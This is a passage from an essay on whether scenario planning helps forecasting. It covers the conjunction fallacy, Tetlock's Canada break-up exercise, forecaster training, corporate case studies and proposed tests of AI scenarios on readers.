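This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how probable a description is by how well it fits. "Feminist" suits Linda and "bank teller" doesn't, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" makes the description fit her better, even though it applies to fewer women.

Some psychologists object that the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, a reasonable reading in conversation. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out in several ways. When they changed the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When students chose which statement to bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% made the mistake. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% did. Clearer wording and training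 therefore help, but many people still get it wrong.

Knowing the subject does little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank the symptoms a patient might have, for example after a blood clot in the lung, by how likely they were. On average, 91% ranked the combination of a rare symptom and a common one as more likely than the rare symptom alone, although a combination can never be more likely than one of its parts. In a later discussion with another group of doctors, most seemed dismayed to have made such an elementary error.

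The experiment closest to scenario planning took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations in 1983. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Each analyst saw only one version, so the objection about contrasting the two statements doesn't apply.

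The invasion probably made the suspension seem more likely by supplying a reason for it. Another experiment supports this explanation. When students considered a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% mistakenly thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age referred to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the mistake.

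AI scenarios are full of reasons why the events they describe would happen. A reader may find "a new training method makes AI agents reliable, and they displace millions of office workers by 2032" more likely than "AI displaces millions of office workers by 2032". A writer adds the training method to explain the forecast, but each added detail can only lower the probability of the whole story.

### Seven likely steps

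The probability that a story comes true is the probability of its first step multiplied by the probability of each later step, given that all earlier steps have happened. In this invented example, every step has an 80% chance.

| Step | Chance if the earlier steps have happened | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most remote office work by 2030 | 80% | 80% |
| The software costs less than the staff | 80% | 64% |
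| Banks and insurers let it handle whole cases | 80% | 51% |
| Regulators allow this to continue | 80% | 41% |
| Firms stop hiring trainees | 80% | 33% |
| Graduate unemployment doubles | 80% | 26% |
| The government introduces a basic income | 80% | 21% |

If a scenario has seven steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole scenario has about a 21% chance. A reader who finds each step convincing may think the whole scenario has about an 80% chance, but that would require a chance of about 97% for each step. The calculation already accounts for connections between the steps, since each 80% assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

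Stories can also make people underestimate a danger. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make an outcome reached by one series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose an AI system has seven independent safeguards, each with a 97% chance of working, and an accident happens if any one of them fails. A story about one particular safeguard failing describes a 3% risk, which may seem remote, but the chance that at least one of the seven fails is 19%.

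Defenders of scenarios reply that a scenario can be useful even if events are unlikely to follow its exact path. In the example above, the government might also introduce a basic income for other reasons, such as a recession or a change of ruling party. If there is a 25% chance of this when the story fails, the overall chance of a basic income is about 41%, compared with 21% through the story alone. An official who prepared to run a basic income would find that work useful whichever way it came about.

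The reply works for plans that deal with something many scenarios share, but not for plans that depend on the details of one. A college that can quickly open retraining courses will find them useful whether office workers lose their jobs to AI agents, cheaper chatbots or foreign competitors. An investor who buys shares in the company that wins the AI race in one scenario needs that company to win.

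A scenario can also show that something is possible, because this takes only one believable route to it. Tversky and Kahneman accept this use and agree that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

### What happened when experts imagined the break-up of Canada?

Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had collected experts' forecasts for almost 20 years and sorted the experts by how they thought. "Hedgehogs" applied one big idea to everything, while "foxes" combined many smaller ideas and changed their minds more readily. Foxes generally forecast better.

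In one exercise, held around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, experts estimated how likely Canada was to break up. Their probabilities for the simple question added up to 100%, as they should. The experts then considered more detailed possibilities, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, reports that the probabilities then added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes. According to Econlib (2006), foxes who specialised in the topic made the largest errors.

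The usual remedy is to scale the probabilities down until they add up to 100%, but Collins explains that the foxes' corrected forecasts still differed from their original ones, and that their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

Here is an invented example of how this can happen. An expert gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying together. She then imagines four ways it could break up, finds each fairly plausible, and gives each 15%. The chance of a break-up is now 60%, which adds up to 140% with the 80% for staying together. If she scales both down to total 100%, the chance of a break-up becomes 43%, more than twice her original estimate. Since Canada stayed together, her Brier score (where lower is better) is 0.37. It would have been 0.08 with her original estimate.

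Foxes' judgement probably suffered most because they take unfamiliar possibilities seriously, a habit that usually makes them good forecasters. Hedgehogs avoided the error by dismissing the stranger possibilities, which doesn't mean they reasoned better. This suggests that the people who are best at weighing several points of view may also be the most easily misled by vivid scenarios.

The result may partly reflect the topics Tetlock chose. The exercise made dramatic events seem more likely, and most of those events did not happen. If Canada had broken up, the same error would have improved the experts' scores. Most forecasters expected too little progress on AI tests in 2025, so a similar exercise might have made their forecasts more accurate. That improvement would not have come from better judgement, and the same bias could have led them to overestimate how soon AI would affect employment.

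Scenario planners can also fairly object that Tetlock tested something they advise against, since many of them deliberately avoid probabilities. This is only a partial defence, because a manager who spends two days imagining a future will probably leave with some impression of how likely it is, even if nobody asks her for a number. She also won't notice that her impressions of five futures add up to far more than 100%, because she never writes them down.

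### When an hour of training helped

A later experiment gave more favourable results. Tetlock helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a team that won a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence community. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested whether training improved forecasts over four years of these tournaments. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, the training took less than an hour a year and taught forecasters either scenario development or probabilistic reasoning.

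The scenario group learned to question their assumptions, identify what drives events, and consider the best and worst cases. The other group learned to start from base rates, combine several estimates, use statistical models, and watch for common biases. Both kinds of training improved Brier scores by about 10%. This is a modest gain, about the same as giving an event that happens a 62% chance instead of 60%. But it is good for an hour's work, and Collins notes that attempts to train people out of their biases rarely improve their decisions.

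Scenarios probably helped here but did harm in the Canadian exercise partly because the training taught people to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. Forecasters also used scenarios to answer a specific question with a deadline, instead of exploring one future in more and more detail. Reading a finished story such as *AI 2027* is a different activity, so we can't infer from the 10% figure whether its readers become better forecasters.

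The experiment also provides no evidence that scenarios have a special advantage, because the people who learned about base rates improved about as much. Someone with an hour to prepare for an AI forecast could reasonably choose either method. Base rates are scarce for advanced AI but available for many narrower questions, such as how quickly hospitals adopt new software.

fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a guide to prediction methods, finds strong evidence for selecting and training people to make forecasts. It treats foresight, which includes scenario work, as a separate category because foresight is meant to improve present plans. Accuracy is therefore an incomplete test of scenarios. A company that thought about what to do if its predictions about AI were wrong could make better decisions even if its predictions didn't improve.

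### Do organisations make better decisions with scenarios?

Evidence about decisions is harder to collect. Chermack and colleagues, who introduced a 2026 special issue of *California Management Review* on scenario planning, write that it has "proven advantages" for strategy, learning and decisions, but that it is hard to define and measure. They also report that researchers lack standard criteria for judging whether a scenario is good. Several of them work on scenario planning for a living. None of the four articles they introduce is an experiment comparing people who used scenarios with people who did not.

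In one of the articles, Wade and colleagues examined the public reports of 24 large Australian companies in industries exposed to climate change. Most companies gave little detail about how they built or used their climate scenarios. Only some described a definite change in their investments, business models or handling of risk. The reports can't show everything that happened inside the companies, but they suggest that requiring companies to write scenarios can produce paperwork without changing decisions. The same could happen if a government ordered companies to publish AI scenarios.

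In another article, Sadler-Smith and Metz argue that planners should use intuition more deliberately, but should also test it. An expert's intuition comes from experience of similar situations, so it can make her assume that the future will resemble the past. This is a particular problem when planning for AI, because nobody has lived through the arrival of machines that can do most office work.

Chermack and colleagues cite experimental research, led by their co-author Shardul Phadnis, on how scenarios affect experts' judgement of long-range investments. They summarise it as finding that scenario planning helps leaders develop more flexible strategies.

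A flexible strategy isn't always better. In the earlier example, the retraining scheme that could expand quickly was the best choice only if the ministry noticed the job losses in time. In the special issue, Smit and Moraitis discuss the same trade-off for companies. A firm that waits can adapt to what happens, but one that invests early can get ahead of its rivals. To show that scenarios improved the decision, researchers would have to find that people became more flexible only when the benefits of flexibility outweighed its drawbacks.

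The claim that scenarios reduce overconfidence needs a similar check. Researchers can ask people for ranges that should contain the right answer 80% of the time, such as a range for unemployment in 2030. If a group's ranges contain the right answer 50% of the time before a scenario exercise and 75% afterwards, the exercise has improved the group's judgement. But if the ranges already contained the right answer 80% of the time and the exercise widened them until they contained it 98% of the time, the group has become too unsure. Researchers who measured only the width of the ranges would count both changes as successes.

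Much of the other evidence comes from companies that describe their own experience. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues recommend starting with the "ghost scenario", the future managers already assume without saying so. They describe how this approach was used at the Finnish food maker Fazer and at Unum Limited, a British employee benefits insurer.

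Fazer's planners listed 15 assumptions behind the company's strategy. After a workshop with 20 senior staff, they wrote scenarios that challenged some of those assumptions. The company had mostly thought of climate change as a reason to cut emissions, but the exercise drew its attention to what would happen if the crops it buys began to fail.

Unum sells its insurance through employers, so its business depends on employment. Its executives had expected AI to disrupt employment only moderately. In early 2025, the company's planners developed three alternatives to this ghost scenario, all set in 2040. They varied whether AI mainly replaced jobs or created skilled ones, and how much the government intervened. The planners used AI to write the stories and make a three-minute video of each, then presented them to the executives to test the company's strategy.

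These cases show that scenarios can usefully bring a neglected assumption into a discussion. But neither account can show that the companies made better decisions, because neither company is compared with a similar one that did not use scenarios. The accounts are also not independent, since a manager from each company helped write the article. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce the stories and videos by 40% to 50%, but this is not evidence of better judgement.

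Ramirez and colleagues praise the videos for engaging the executives and reducing misunderstandings, but the videos could also cause the problem that Tversky and Kahneman identified. A film of daily life in 2040 is full of persuasive detail, so it may make that future seem more likely than a page of text would. A company could check this by asking its executives, before and after they watch, how likely they think that future is.

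Comparing the profits of many companies can also mislead. Suppose scenarios have no effect on profits, but successful companies are more likely to have the staff and money to write them. Of 100 companies, 50 are profitable, and 30 of these use scenarios. Only 10 of the 50 unprofitable companies do. A researcher would find that 75% of the companies with scenarios are profitable, compared with 33% of the rest.

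Measuring profits several years after the scenario work would help rule out the possibility that profits came first, but good management could still have caused both the scenario work and the profits. To rule that out, researchers would have to choose at random which companies or departments receive help with scenarios, then follow the decisions of both groups.

### How could researchers test AI scenarios on readers?

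The experiments on Linda, Poland and Canada were not about AI, so applying their results to readers of AI scenarios takes some guesswork. The survey by Karger and colleagues can't show how AI scenarios affect people's forecasts, because everyone in it read the same three descriptions of AI progress and no comparison group made forecasts without them.

A simple experiment could copy the one in Istanbul. Half of the participants would estimate the chance that AI can do most remote office work by 2030. The other half would estimate the chance both that a new training method makes AI agents reliable and that AI can do most remote office work by 2030. If the second group gave higher answers, the extra detail would have misled them.

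Testing whether whole scenarios are useful would take longer. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one dated story, several contrasting scenarios, or an equally long factual summary of AI progress. Everyone would then make forecasts for the following year and draw up a plan, such as one for a college's courses. After a year, the researchers could score the forecasts. They could also ask judges who don't know what each person read to test the plans against new scenarios.

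The two results might well differ. People who read several scenarios could make slightly worse forecasts, as Tetlock's foxes did, but write plans that fail less badly when AI develops unexpectedly. Whether the scenarios helped would then depend on what the readers needed. A trader in AI shares, who needs accurate forecasts, might prefer the factual summary, while a college principal, who needs a sound plan, might prefer the scenarios.

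### Joining scenarios to forecasting questions

In 2020 J. Peter Scoblic, who studies strategic foresight, and Tetlock proposed a way to combine the strengths of scenario planning and forecasting. Planners write several contrasting futures and ask what they would expect to see in the next year or two if each one were on its way. They turn these signs into questions with a deadline and a checkable answer, and forecasters give each a probability. Convergence Analysis similarly argues that AI scenarios can help researchers identify the right questions to forecast.

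Short deadlines are useful because forecasters can learn from the results, and because long-range forecasts are much less dependable. *Long range subjective probability*, which studies forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead, acknowledges many reasons to doubt such forecasts in world politics and has only a modest goal.

Suppose an accountancy institute wants to distinguish two broad futures. In one, firms hand whole projects to AI, as in the British scenario Transformation Economy. In the other, people stay involved in most tasks, as in Augmented Growth. For simplicity, the institute considers only these two and gives the first a 40% chance. It asks forecasters whether the four largest accountancy firms in Britain will hire at least 20% fewer trainees in 2028 than in 2027.

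The institute thinks there is a 70% chance of such a fall if firms are beginning to hand over whole projects and a 30% chance if they are not. If the fall happens, the probability of the first future becomes

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 61%

If it doesn't happen, the probability drops from 40% to 22%. Either answer therefore tells the institute something.

The forecasts can also give the institute early warning. By the institute's figures, the chance of a fall in hiring is 46% (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3). If skilled forecasters put it at 60%, they may know something that the institute doesn't. To get 60% from its own formula, the institute would have to raise the probability of the first future from 40% to 75%. It could then start revising its training courses a year or more before the hiring figures come out.

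This depends heavily on the 70% and the 30%, which are only the institute's judgement. If the right figures were 55% and 45%, a fall in hiring would raise the probability of the first future only from 40% to 45%. A forecasting tournament can test how well forecasters predict trainee numbers, but not whether those numbers are a good sign of which future is coming.

Asking several questions helps if each provides separate evidence. If the answers to three independent questions like this one all pointed to the first future, its probability would rise to 89%. But a recession could reduce trainee hiring at accountancy firms, banks and law firms at the same time, and the institute might mistake that fall for an effect of AI. It should also ask about something that a recession would affect but AI would not, such as the hiring of trainee hotel managers. If that fell just as sharply, AI would be a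 less likely explanation.

The forecasters may also be less skilled at AI questions than at others. Convergence Analysis cites a review of a 2019 AI tournament on the prediction platform Metaculus, in which the platform's forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, which covered different AI questions, was more favourable but still described AI questions as generally harder. The institute could reduce this risk by asking not only about AI capabilities but also about hiring, prices and regulations, for which forecasters may have better base rates.

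Despite these weaknesses, the method addresses two of the problems that Tversky, Kahneman and Tetlock found. Forecasters judge one short question at a time instead of estimating the chance of a long story, and the institute has to write down probabilities that add up to 100%. It should also record its 70% and 30% before the hiring figures arrive. Otherwise, a planner who favours one future could decide afterwards that she had expected the result all along.
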